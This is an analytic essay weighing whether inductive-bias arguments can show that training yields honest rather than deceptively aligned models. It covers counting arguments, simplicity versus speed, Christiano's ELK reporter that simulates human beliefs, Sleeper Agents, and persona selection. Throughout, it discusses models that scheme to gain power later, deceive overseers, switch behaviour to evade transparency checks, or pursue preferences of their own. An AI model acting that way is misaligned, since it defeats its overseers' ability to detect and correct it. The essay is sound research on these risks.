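The post argues that $\lambda$ is probably large enough, because storing a fact is usually more efficient than finding it again, which requires searching through other candidates every time. It cites chess programs as a possible source of evidence, since matching a few years of human improvements to their search rules takes an exponential increase in computing power. The post presents this as a vague intuition and invites others to measure the rate.

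Its conclusion is also limited in scope. A deceptive model could still arise through path dependence. A model with memory that lasts across episodes can work out its strategy once instead of repeating the reasoning in every episode. And the "honest" program may pursue a proxy that fails outside training.

Carlsmith reaches a similar view with a toy calculation. He supposes that a network can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence and that deciding to play along takes ten of them. Scheming then uses 0.1% of the available computation, while the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He judges that the speed disadvantage outweighs the simplicity benefit, even before counting the work of looking for a safe moment to defect. However, the calculation assumes that a percentage point of computation matters about as much as a percentage point of parameters, which is another exchange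 rate nobody has measured. Carlsmith adds that the speed disadvantage would shrink if the network could do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work.

Hubinger discounts speed because of a phenomenon called double descent. As developers make a network larger, its errors on new data first fall, then rise to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit its training data, then fall again. Hubinger shows the effect in language models trained to translate, where the variable is the size of the model's internal representation. He treats a small model as a fast one, so the fastest model that fits the data is the one at the peak, which generalises worst. He infers that simplicity describes real-world data better than speed does, and that developers who want models that generalise well will therefore keep moving away from speed.

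This is decent evidence against an extreme preference for speed, but honesty may not require one. The post on speed and simplicity argues that moderate speed pressure would do little harm to performance, and that limited computing budgets already impose some. Carlsmith agrees that if scheming's disadvantage in speed is much larger than its advantage in simplicity, a slight preference for speed may be enough. He also cites Rohin Shah's observation that current models do not fit all their training data, which makes it less clear how the curve applies to them.

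Size is also an imperfect proxy for speed, because widening a network's internal representation adds computation to each layer without adding layers, while Carlsmith's estimate concerns sequential steps. The smallest network that fits also has the fewest parameters, so someone could read the same graph as evidence against one kind of simplicity bias.

Hubinger sees some promise in rewarding short computation on each input rather than capping the longest computation allowed. Deceptive reasoning would then be unnecessary computation on easy inputs, but he thinks it could persist on inputs that need long reasoning anyway.

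### Counting goals and counting functions

Before comparing the simplest goals, Hubinger's talk gives a rougher argument based on counting. There is essentially one way to be Christ and there are several ways to be Luther, but a Pascal can have almost any long-term goal. Carlsmith calls the general form the counting argument. Many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so, other things equal, we should expect training to find a schemer.

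Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. There are far more ways for a network to overfit (fit its training data but fail on new inputs) than to generalise correctly, because generalising requires particular answers on new inputs and overfitting allows almost any. By this reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible totals, which leaves

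$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

functions that get every training example right. The share of these that get even half of the other sums right was too small for their mathematical software to compute. The network generalised anyway. Nor can one say that the bad networks were out of reach, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding poor performance on held-out data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, did about as well as chance on new examples, and often lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

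Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability without a reason to favour some. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of 50%. Treating every orientation of a falling die as equally likely implies that dice will often come to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope accept that coins and dice follow the rule in ordinary use, but only because people make them that way.

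One could try to save the counting argument by applying indifference only to whatever is most fundamental. If a model's goals explain its behaviour, it might make sense to count goals but not behaviours, and the parody would fail. Belrose and Pope answer that goals are just a convenient description of patterns of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough plans, they argue, it would pick one that fools the classifier, such as having staff clean the room forever and never operate, rather than start plotting against lawyers. Carlsmith objects that someone who buys a ticket because they want to visit New York really has a goal that explains the purchase, and that AI systems might come to plan in the same way. This disagreement is about what advanced models will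 be like, so measuring current inductive biases would not resolve it.

### Counting algorithms

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the programs that compute them. He asked how likely a random string of bits is to begin with a given program. For a program of $n$ bits, the probability is $2^{-n}$, because the bits after the program can take any value.

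Suppose that the rule for addition takes $n$ bits. A memorising program takes $2n$ bits for its basic machinery and another $m$ bits to fix its answers on new inputs. There are $2^m$ such programs, each with probability $2^{-(2n+m)}$, and together they have probability

$$2^m \times 2^{-(2n+m)} = 2^{-2n}.$$

The number of ways to fill in the unseen answers cancels out, and the rule leads by a factor of $2^n$. With $n = 20$, that is about a million to one, however large $m$ is. So counting algorithms, unlike counting functions, correctly predicts that networks generalise.

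Hubinger then applies the method to deception. Suppose the simplest aligned goal takes $a$ bits, specifying that a model has some long-term goal takes $l$ bits, and specifying which one takes $b'$ more. If $a = 30$, $l = 20$ and $b' = 15$, the simplest deceptive goal takes 35 bits, 5 more than the aligned goal. But if any long-term goal will do, the last 15 bits are unnecessary. Deceptive models as a class then have probability $2^{-20}$, compared with $2^{-30}$ for the aligned goal, which is a 10-bit advantage. Hubinger adds that he worries precisely because models don't overfit, since he sees deception as a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of training data.

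The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. In this example, the 10-bit lead would disappear if only one long-term goal in 1,024 made playing along worthwhile. Carlsmith's doubts about whether scheming is worthwhile are relevant here, because the goal must be ambitious enough, and the prospect of later power good enough, to justify the effort. Another commenter pointed out that Hubinger had left out goals that track reward very closely but are neither exactly right nor deceptive. Hubinger agreed, and defended the model as deliberately simple.

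One of the essay's authors objected, more fundamentally, that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed structure and does not search over programs of different lengths, so a theorem about random bit strings may not apply to it. Hubinger answered that the formalism can be adapted to programs of fixed size, and that its main use was to prevent mistakes such as counting functions. He would be happy to count parameter settings directly, but he didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do so effectively.

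Hubinger also conceded that finding a prior that reasonably rules out deceptive alignment seemed "quite out of reach". He had once thought that a preference for small circuits might do it, but had changed his mind. He now expected more from experiments than from theory, and cited his team's Sleeper Agents work, in which they deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into models and then failed to train it out. When a critic objected that this was weak evidence about deception that arises on its own, Hubinger withdrew his claim to have disproved the idea that training would remove deceptive reasoning, though he still considered the evidence strong.

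### Arguing from ignorance and arguing from a theory

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith distinguishes two arguments for expecting scheming. The first is that we know little about the inductive biases of training, so we should assign scheming substantial probability. The second is that training has a particular known bias, such as one towards simplicity, and that this bias favours schemers.

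Carlsmith puts most weight on a version of the argument from ignorance that he calls the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to expect otherwise. He admits that this is "not especially principled". He doesn't infer probabilities directly from the number of possible goals, because selection can overcome very lopsided numbers. If there were $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent halved the options, 100 steps would make up the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million. This only works if training gives some advantage to models that don't scheme. Carlsmith hopes it does, because schemers have to do extra reasoning.

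Carlsmith defends the hazy argument with the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, it is reasonable to think he may well have eaten Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob once went golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting would have given the wrong answer there, but that is little evidence about his taste in food. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had looked. Its absence counts against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming.

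Belrose and Pope sketch a theory of what training favours. They cite evidence that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer must change its behaviour drastically on subtle evidence that it can now escape, so this bias should count against it. Carlsmith asks in what sense a schemer behaves differently after training, since it pursues the same goal throughout. The bias therefore can't support either side until someone decides whether it applies to the schemer's outputs, which change abruptly, or to its goal, which stays the same.

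Carlsmith's 25% is his overall probability, after weighing all of these considerations, that a model performs well in substantial part as a way to gain power later. He assumes that the model is goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human level, and that developers have trained it by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope's 0.1% is for scheming that emerges spontaneously in future AI systems and doesn't assume those conditions, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. At face value, they differ by a factor of about 333 in odds, or 8.4 bits. A few of the unmeasured quantities in these arguments could easily account for that gap, and the value of 50 spare parameters could account for it several times over.

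Both sides of the exchange now agree that counting functions doesn't show what training will produce, because that reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will overfit. But the fact that networks generalise doesn't settle which of the remaining theories is right. A bias towards short programs, from which Hubinger expects deception, could explain it, and so could a bias towards smooth functions, from which Belrose and Pope expect honesty. To decide between the theories, researchers need cases where the two biases favour different models and where they can check which model training produced.

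## The argument that such reasoning is too speculative for safety

When careful people reason about deceptive alignment and arrive at figures as far apart as 25% and 0.1%, one reasonable reaction is to keep this kind of reasoning out of safety claims altogether. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Researchers understand the inductive biases of large networks poorly.
2. A rationale that rests only on these biases must be right before training begins, because nothing that happens in training would show that it has failed.
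3. A tendency is not a guarantee, and a single failure may be irreversible.
4. Designers choose the story that favours their own plan.

If all four hold, nobody should call a system safe just because training seems likely to favour the safe model.

### What researchers know about the biases

Developers align models mostly by choosing their training data, such as examples of good behaviour or records of people's preferences. The data shape structures inside the network, and those structures determine how the model behaves on new inputs. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody understands this process well enough, so there is "no current basis for confidence" in anyone's ability to align advanced AI systems.

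A natural reply is that researchers already know quite a lot about inductive biases. Deep linear networks, which are simplified neural networks, learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Small language models learn which pairs of words go together before they learn longer sequences, and learn to match nested brackets later still. Engineers also built today's AI systems with almost no theory of how structure affects generalisation, so perhaps trial and error will be enough for alignment too.

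Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer this last point with the history of the steam engine. Engineers developed it by tinkering, but fatal accidents at higher pressures and temperatures led to government investigations, and making engines safe came to require a theory of thermodynamics. The analogy is fair, but it also shows that trial and error worked as long as people could survive the errors and study them.

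The other results are real knowledge about the order in which networks learn patterns, but a developer can't tell from them whether a network will report its own beliefs or predict what its graders want to hear. The first premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Researchers know some of the biases, but not what these biases imply for the properties that matter to safety.

### Simplicity may favour the wrong model

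For example, many rationales are based on the assumption that a bias towards simplicity favours the wanted model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that it may work against that model, because human values are complicated. Suppose developers write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together single out one way of behaving. To behave that way, a model may have to represent many exceptions and fine moral distinctions, whereas a rule of thumb that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler.

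They support this with singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a region of parameter settings around a simple, misaligned solution, and $\mathcal{V}$ a region around a complex, aligned one. Let $a$ be the extra average loss of the simple solution, and $c$ the extra complexity of the aligned one. (Complexity here depends on how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters move away from the solution, so a solution in a broad, flat basin counts as simple.) After $n$ training examples, leaving out smaller terms,

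$$\log \frac{p_n(\mathcal{U})}{p_n(\mathcal{V})} \approx c \log n - a n.$$

The misaligned solution is more probable as long as $n / \log n < c/a$. With $a = 0.001$ and $c = 100$, that holds up to about 1.4 million examples. At one million examples, the misaligned solution leads by about 550 bits, and at two million the aligned one leads by about 790. So even when the data single out the aligned behaviour, there may be too few examples to make the aligned solution more probable.

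If both solutions fit equally well, $a$ is zero and more data never help. The misaligned solution's lead grows because each region also contains nearby settings, and additional data count against more of the complex solution's neighbours. The odds between two fixed functions would stay the same.

This mechanism is possible, but there is little evidence that it harms alignment. The theory mostly concerns Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first approached a simple solution to a regression task and then moved to a more complex one, as the formula would suggest. The experiment supports the existence of the bias, but the bias there favoured the solution that most people would want, since the simple solution generalised and the complex one memorised.

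The argument also assumes that acting on human values takes much more complexity than understanding them. Carlsmith estimates that adopting a known concept as a goal takes only about 50 bits, which suggests otherwise. Both positions are defensible, and this is a problem for any rationale that appeals to simplicity, because a developer who knows that training favours simple models, but not which candidate is simpler, cannot use that preference to predict which one training will produce.

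### No warning during training

According to summaries of Hubinger's 2021 post, he considered the lack of feedback an especially serious weakness of rationales based on inductive bias. If the honest question-answerer and the grader-pleaser would answer the training questions the same way, their answers don't change the odds between them. A developer who was 90% confident at the start that the model would be honest should therefore still be 90% confident after months of improving scores.

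The 2021 post's own example, as the summaries describe it, went wrong in this way. A network trained to recognise cats was expected to learn the visual cues that humans use. Evidence now suggests that image networks often use different cues, so this expectation was at least partly wrong. The classifier's score would not have revealed the error, which people found by studying image networks in other ways.

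A defender could reply that developers can do the same, by testing the nudge on small models first or by inspecting the large model as it trains. Both are good ideas, but inspection adds a second source of support, and the premise only covers rationales without one. Testing small models is a better reply because it provides evidence about the bias itself. But the tests happen before the large model is trained, and a bias can change direction as models grow. The second premise therefore withstands the reply, and it is the strongest of the four.

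### Tendencies and irreversible failures

People easily mistake "a bad model could get through training" for "a bad model will get through". *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, whose author admits to having recently made this kind of mistake, distinguishes two situations that people confuse. A misaligned AI that is choosing its actions works against its overseers, so blocking most of its harmful strategies achieves little, because it can use one of the others. Gradient descent is not an adversary, so if half of the policies it might find are aligned, the chance of an aligned one is 50%. The risk from training therefore depends on how common bad models are, not just on whether they exist.

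So the third premise is true but doesn't rule out nudges. A 20-bit nudge is only a tendency, but it leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The premise does mean that a nudge needs to be stronger, particularly if developers will rely on it many times. If each of 100 independent training runs has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If the 1% is instead doubt about a single fact that all the runs share, the overall chance stays at 1%, but if one run fails, they all do.

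If a failure is irreversible, people also can't correct a mistaken estimate in the usual way. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worry that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, and that clear warnings would come only when the danger is close. Steam engineers could investigate an explosion and build a better boiler, but after an irreversible failure there might be nobody able to do the same.

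### The convenient story

The fourth premise has little direct evidence. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* credits Ryan Greenblatt with the general point that people tend to plan too optimistically. A commenter on Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) expected many AI labs to be satisfied once they could tell a story about how their scheme works, but no one has backed this prediction with a survey of actual rationales.

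Still, the opportunity exists. An author can choose the programming language that measures simplicity, the exchange rate between simplicity and speed, and whether to count functions or algorithms, and any of these choices can reverse the conclusion. Suppose there are ten equally defensible measures. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the wanted model if training really does favour it, and a 30% chance if not. A favourable result on a measure chosen in advance would double the odds that the nudge is real. If the author tries all ten and reports one that came out well, the odds rise by only about 3%, because even without a real nudge at least one measure would come out well 97% of the time. (This assumes that the measures err independently.)

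The fourth premise is a good reason to have someone other than its author try to refute the argument, but it can't show that the argument is false, because a biased author can still be right. Pessimists can also pick convenient measures.

### The worst-case standard

Christiano, an alignment theorist, works by proposing a way to train AI and then trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the proposal if he finds such a story, or if the training would cost too much to compete with ordinary methods. Most techniques for avoiding deception depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise, but he wants one that works whatever those facts turn out to be.

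Christiano sets a low bar for "plausible": in a reply to a comment, he wrote that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible. Some stories fail this test. One, in which an AI models the entire world atom by atom, including the computer it runs on, is impossible because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of itself. But the proposal that the story was meant to refute soon failed anyway, because a version of the story with a less detailed but still alien model of the world caused the same problem.

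*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes how cryptographers similarly design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, even though most messages have none, because a solution to the hard case also works in easier ones.

### A model that knows about the robbery

The best-known application of this standard is the report by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI called the SmartVault, which operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

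Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture. For the predictor to predict the footage correctly in such a case, its internal calculations must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

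Two quite different reporters could result. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

On the simple scenes both reporters answer correctly, so their training scores are identical. If the vault later uses a trick that no human would notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. The simulator can even score better in training if the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, because it reproduces those mistakes while the translator's correct answers are marked wrong.

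### Why "the honest one is simpler" is not enough

The translator has a decent simplicity argument in its favour. The simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person thinks, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. A complexity penalty would therefore seem to favour honesty.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's complexity depends only on the human, so it stays fixed as the predictor grows, while the translator's complexity can keep rising. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits. The translator takes one million if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, and its size triples with each step down to molecules, atoms and fields. The translator is 9 million bits simpler than the simulator with solid objects and one million bits simpler with atoms, but with fields it takes 27 million bits, 17 million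 more than the simulator. A developer who had tested only the first three predictors would have found that the honest translator was simpler every time.

Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't particularly realistic, and they don't claim to know which reporter gradient descent would find. They don't need to know under their standard, because a training method must not fail in any case that could happen, however unlikely. It may well be true that the translator is probably simpler in real networks, but that claim still allows for cases in which the simulator is simpler, and one such case is enough to reject the method.

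Penalising computation works somewhat better, because the simulator has to reason through a human's whole model of the world, while the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, even looking up an answer could take a lot of computation, and the human reasoning needed for the training questions might take fairly little. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some training set would give the translator a large enough advantage, and they left the idea open.

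They also considered rewarding reporters that can answer from an early stage of the predictor's calculations, reasoning that the diamond's fate comes before the footage of it. Their counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it, so the dishonest answer is available before the honest one.

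The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to submit proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes for getting past every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC grouped about 90% of the submissions into families and organised them by the counterexamples they faced.

One family of prize-winning proposals relied on smoothness, the bias that Belrose and Pope expect to produce honesty. In an example series of robberies, the thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera faster each time, until the screen goes up between two frames. Little else differs between the last two robberies, so the translator's answers barely change. The simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe" because the camera no longer shows the screen going up. A penalty on abrupt changes should therefore favour the translator.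 ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely alters it but greatly changes what it describes, so an honest translator's answers would also change abruptly.

### Whether anything can meet the standard

Christiano, the main advocate of this standard, put the chance of finding a strategy that appears to meet it at 25–50% and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. For the narrower problem of the reporter, he gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible. The standard may well be unattainable, then. Research could still benefit, because he expects even a failed search to identify the situations that make alignment hard. But a developer deciding whether to deploy a system could not use the standard to choose between two methods if no method can meet it.

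The standard could also reject methods that work. Training the reporter on easy questions may produce the translator, and Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that translation is the most natural way to answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says the failures in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". The standard rejects both a method that fails in half of all cases and one that fails in one case in a million, so a developer learns very little about risk from a rejection.

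Defenders of the standard can answer that the risks from many unlikely stories add up. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling the training data, and guesses that there are about 100 scenarios of similar plausibility. If each had a 0.1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5%. This is a good reason to look hard for such stories and fix the problems they expose. But the argument depends on adding up probabilities, which the standard doesn't allow.

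Passing would not guarantee safety either. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments and some years in which people look for a plausible failure and don't find one, rather than a proof. So even the strictest form of the view ends in a judgement about how likely it is that everyone has missed something.

### Doubt about predictions of disaster

The first premise weakens arguments that predict disaster as much as reassuring ones, because it implies that nobody can tell whether simplicity favours the translator or the simulator. It counts against Hubinger's expectation of deception and against the claim that complex human values put aligned models at a disadvantage. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are mostly careful here, calling their mathematics a proof of concept for what training could do.

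But the two sides do not always need the same amount of evidence. A developer who claims 99% confidence in safety has to be right about both the direction and the strength of the bias. A critic of that claim only has to show that the chance of failure is above 1%, which ignorance about the bias can easily justify. A critic who claims that disaster is 99% likely needs as much evidence as the developer.

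The remaining premises are therefore reasons against high confidence in either direction when that confidence rests only on inductive bias, but they do not justify excluding inductive-bias arguments from safety claims altogether. The lack of feedback, the most serious of the four problems, applies only to a rationale that has no other support.

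## The argument that every realistic rationale depends on it

Keeping inductive-bias arguments out of safety claims may not even be possible. According to the indispensability argument, every realistic training rationale contains one, whether or not its author states it:

1. Training covers a finite number of inputs, and many different models fit any such set.
2. The constraints that developers know how to impose leave some unwanted models among those that fit.
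3. These models act differently outside training, so any claim about what the trained model will do there needs a premise about which of them training favours.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about finite training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments, a language model can receive about $10^{47}$ different prompts just ten fragments long, and no developer can train on more than a tiny fraction of them. The claim about constraints describes the current state of the field, which could change. When Hubinger and colleagues tried to single out a purely predictive model, their constraints failed to rule out five of the nine candidates, including a deceptive agent.

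"Realistic" limits the argument to systems that could do serious harm and whose tasks are too varied for training to cover. It excludes, for example, a network that can only output "thneeb" or "not a thneeb" and whose answer nobody relies on, because that network is harmless whichever model training produces.

### No free lunch

The logic goes back at least to David Hume, who pointed out in the eighteenth century that the sun's having risen every day doesn't imply that it will rise tomorrow. Anyone who predicts a sunrise assumes that the future will resemble the past, and no one can prove this assumption from past experience without relying on it.

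The "no free lunch" theorems make a similar point by counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Someone observes that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and wants to know what 0 gives. There are $19^{16}$ rules that fit these observations, about 288 quintillion, and each possible answer for 0 is given by one nineteenth of them. If all these rules are equally likely, the observer has learned nothing about what 0 gives.

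Most people would guess the rule $f_1(x) = x$. But the rule

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19},$$

which keeps only the remainder after division by 19, fits equally well and gives 9 for an input of 0. One might say that $f_1$ is a better bet because it belongs to a family of only 361 straight-line rules, while $f_2$ belongs to a family of 130,321 cubics, some of which would fit by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that $f_2$ also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$. That family looks contrived, but only to someone who already prefers straight lines.

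The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with an invented colour. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds examined later. A deceptively aligned model is a grue-like possibility because it behaves well up to some point and differently afterwards.

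Experience alone can't supply the missing preference. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures each born with one of the rules. Every day the environment presents a number, and a creature survives only if its rule returns that number. After days with 4, 8 and 11, the survivors all handle those inputs correctly. But if the original population contained every rule equally often, only one survivor in 19 will get through a day with a new number. The same counting argument applies to learning which biases work, because a bias that succeeded on every past problem could still fail on the next one.

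*The Alignment Trap* (2025) takes this kind of reasoning much further and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". It argues that developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for good behaviour, but that teaching those rules would take examples that cover all of them. The conclusion doesn't follow, because training can find the right rule even when the examples don't guarantee it. The network that learned addition was trained on only 992 of the 100 million possible sums, and it still generalised.

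### The premise behind behavioural tests

Testing a model on inputs it didn't see in training may not remove the dependence on inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a statistician who draws rules at random from those that fit the training data until one also passes such a test. On inputs that were in neither the training data nor the test, that rule still does no better than chance.

The argument that every realistic rationale depends on inductive bias is wrong, though, about average performance under unchanging conditions. This is because testing can bound the average failure rate however the model works inside. If testers draw inputs at random from the same source as the inputs the model will face in use, 1,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

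Safety claims usually have to cover more than the cases tested. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that has gone a million miles without trouble. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the car's record may no longer apply. Random tests also miss rare failures. A model that fails on one input in ten million would pass a million such tests about 90% of the time.

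Developers can't test a model on some of the most important inputs. In a later essay on controlling what AI systems are motivated to do, Carlsmith calls this the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes". The only direct way to find out whether a model would take a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe is to give it one and run the risk. Developers must therefore infer what it would do from its behaviour on safe inputs. This inference works only if training favours models that act the same way on safe and dangerous inputs, which is a premise about inductive bias.

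### The premise behind transparency checks

A rationale based on transparency checks still depends on an inductive-bias argument, even though the checks look inside the model. According to summaries of Hubinger's 2021 post, such a rationale would claim that the checks rule out every simple model that misses the training goal, and that any other such model is too complex for training to find. The second claim is the inductive-bias argument, and it is harder to defend than it looks because a model may not need any extra complexity to evade a check.

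Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example of this in *The Persona Selection Model*. Suppose a language model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to imitate an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it might learn to imitate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Both versions would give the same denials, even though Alice knows about the Olympics and Bob doesn't.

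A check for internal signs of lying would probably catch the lying Alice and could easily miss the switch to Bob. To rely on that check, the developers would have to argue that training favours the lying Alice over the switch to Bob, and it is hard to see why it would.

Marks and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about looking inside models. They expect models to represent deception with concepts learned from human text, so researchers can use that text to study those concepts. But they note that concepts a model reuses from human text may be easier to interpret than those it learns later. If so, researchers would mostly find the reused ones and overestimate how common reuse is.

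### The premise behind training on human text

Developers who train a model on human writing might expect it to keep a human-like character. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic have developed this idea into a theory, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters, or "personas", while learning to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. If the theory is right, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, which people know how to look for.

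The theory explains why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, and why this doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code. According to Marks and colleagues, unrequested sabotage is evidence of a malicious character, whereas requested sabotage is evidence of one that follows instructions.

But human text alone doesn't guarantee a human-like agent. Networks have learned to play chess and Go extremely well through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. The later training of a language model might do the same. Marks and colleagues give a reason to think it wouldn't: "deep learning likely has an inductive bias towards reuse of existing mechanisms". They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different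 purposes in different animals. They also note that most later training consists of conversations that a human-like character could plausibly have, so a persona is an easy way to fit it.

This is a reasonable argument, and Marks and colleagues explain how it could fail. With more later training, a model has more opportunity to learn new kinds of agency from scratch. A human-like persona might also be of little use to a model that runs hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially, but they call this an intuitive impression.

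One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments counts against the purest version of the theory. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, and had the model continue the user's words. In one example, it chose the preferred task's outcome 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The pattern held across many variants, whereas before the model's later training the odds were typically near even. A model that merely predicted what users write would have no reason to favour the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may be affecting other text the model produces, but they also consider it possible that the underlying network has acquired preferences of its own.

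Even perfect reuse would not settle how the character changes as the model becomes more capable. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that no training text shows a real superintelligence, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate. Human values develop through a different process from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, and the two processes could produce different values. One commenter replied that motivations reinforced throughout training would probably persist, with no sudden break when the model becomes superintelligent. *A case for model persona research* raises the possibility that heavy optimisation always produces certain traits, in which case choosing a good persona may not prevent them. These are all predictions about what training favours, so the disagreement is over which inductive-bias argument to believe.

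### Raising children

Parents face a similar problem. They can't observe how a child will behave as an adult with nobody watching, but many make decent predictions. Marks and colleagues point out that praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. Parents can see this without an experiment because, in effect, they understand children's inductive biases.

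In a related example, Carlsmith says he can be quite confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. So people sometimes deserve a great deal of trust in situations where nobody has tested them. This is probably the best reason to think that arguments about hidden tendencies can support high confidence.

That confidence comes from long experience with minds built much like our own. Nobody has comparable experience with neural networks, which may not learn like people even when they talk like them.

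Parents' understanding may also explain less of their success than the analogy implies. Children share their parents' genes and copy adults who aren't trying to teach them anything, so a parent with a completely mistaken theory of childhood could still raise a kind adult. A developer with a mistaken theory of training can't count on similar influences.

Developers do have some advantages, since they control the rewards and can rerun training with one detail changed. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will soon undergo much more behavioural testing than even the people whose trustworthiness matters most. This testing could make up for some of the missing familiarity, at least for inputs that are safe to test. Even the human record offers little guidance about a system that could take control of the world, because no upbringing has had to prepare a child for that opportunity.

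### From unavoidable to trustworthy

Even if every rationale needs a premise about inductive bias, it doesn't follow that any particular premise is true, or even likely. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The engineers of both periods relied on induction and could hardly have done otherwise, but that didn't make the earlier bridges safe.

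A developer can't defend a specific claim about inductive bias by pointing out that critics rely on induction too. The claim should be judged by how well it has held up when people could check it. The premise that networks usually treat similar inputs similarly has a long record, since it gets a small confirmation whenever a network does well on ordinary new data. Ordinary training scores provide no such record for the premise that a model trained on human approval will want to help people and not just win their approval, because both kinds of model would earn approval.

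The general premise is safer partly because it leaves so much open. For example, it doesn't determine whether a red object of the wrong shape is similar to a thneeb. To draw a conclusion about a model's goals, a developer also has to say which similarities affect how the network generalizes, and the general premise's long record doesn't support that added claim.

Track records prove nothing without a prior bias, as the example of the creatures showed, but this is equally true in physics. Anyone willing to cross a bridge accepts that past success is some guide to the future. It would be inconsistent to accept this and then give an untested premise the same credence as a well-tested one.

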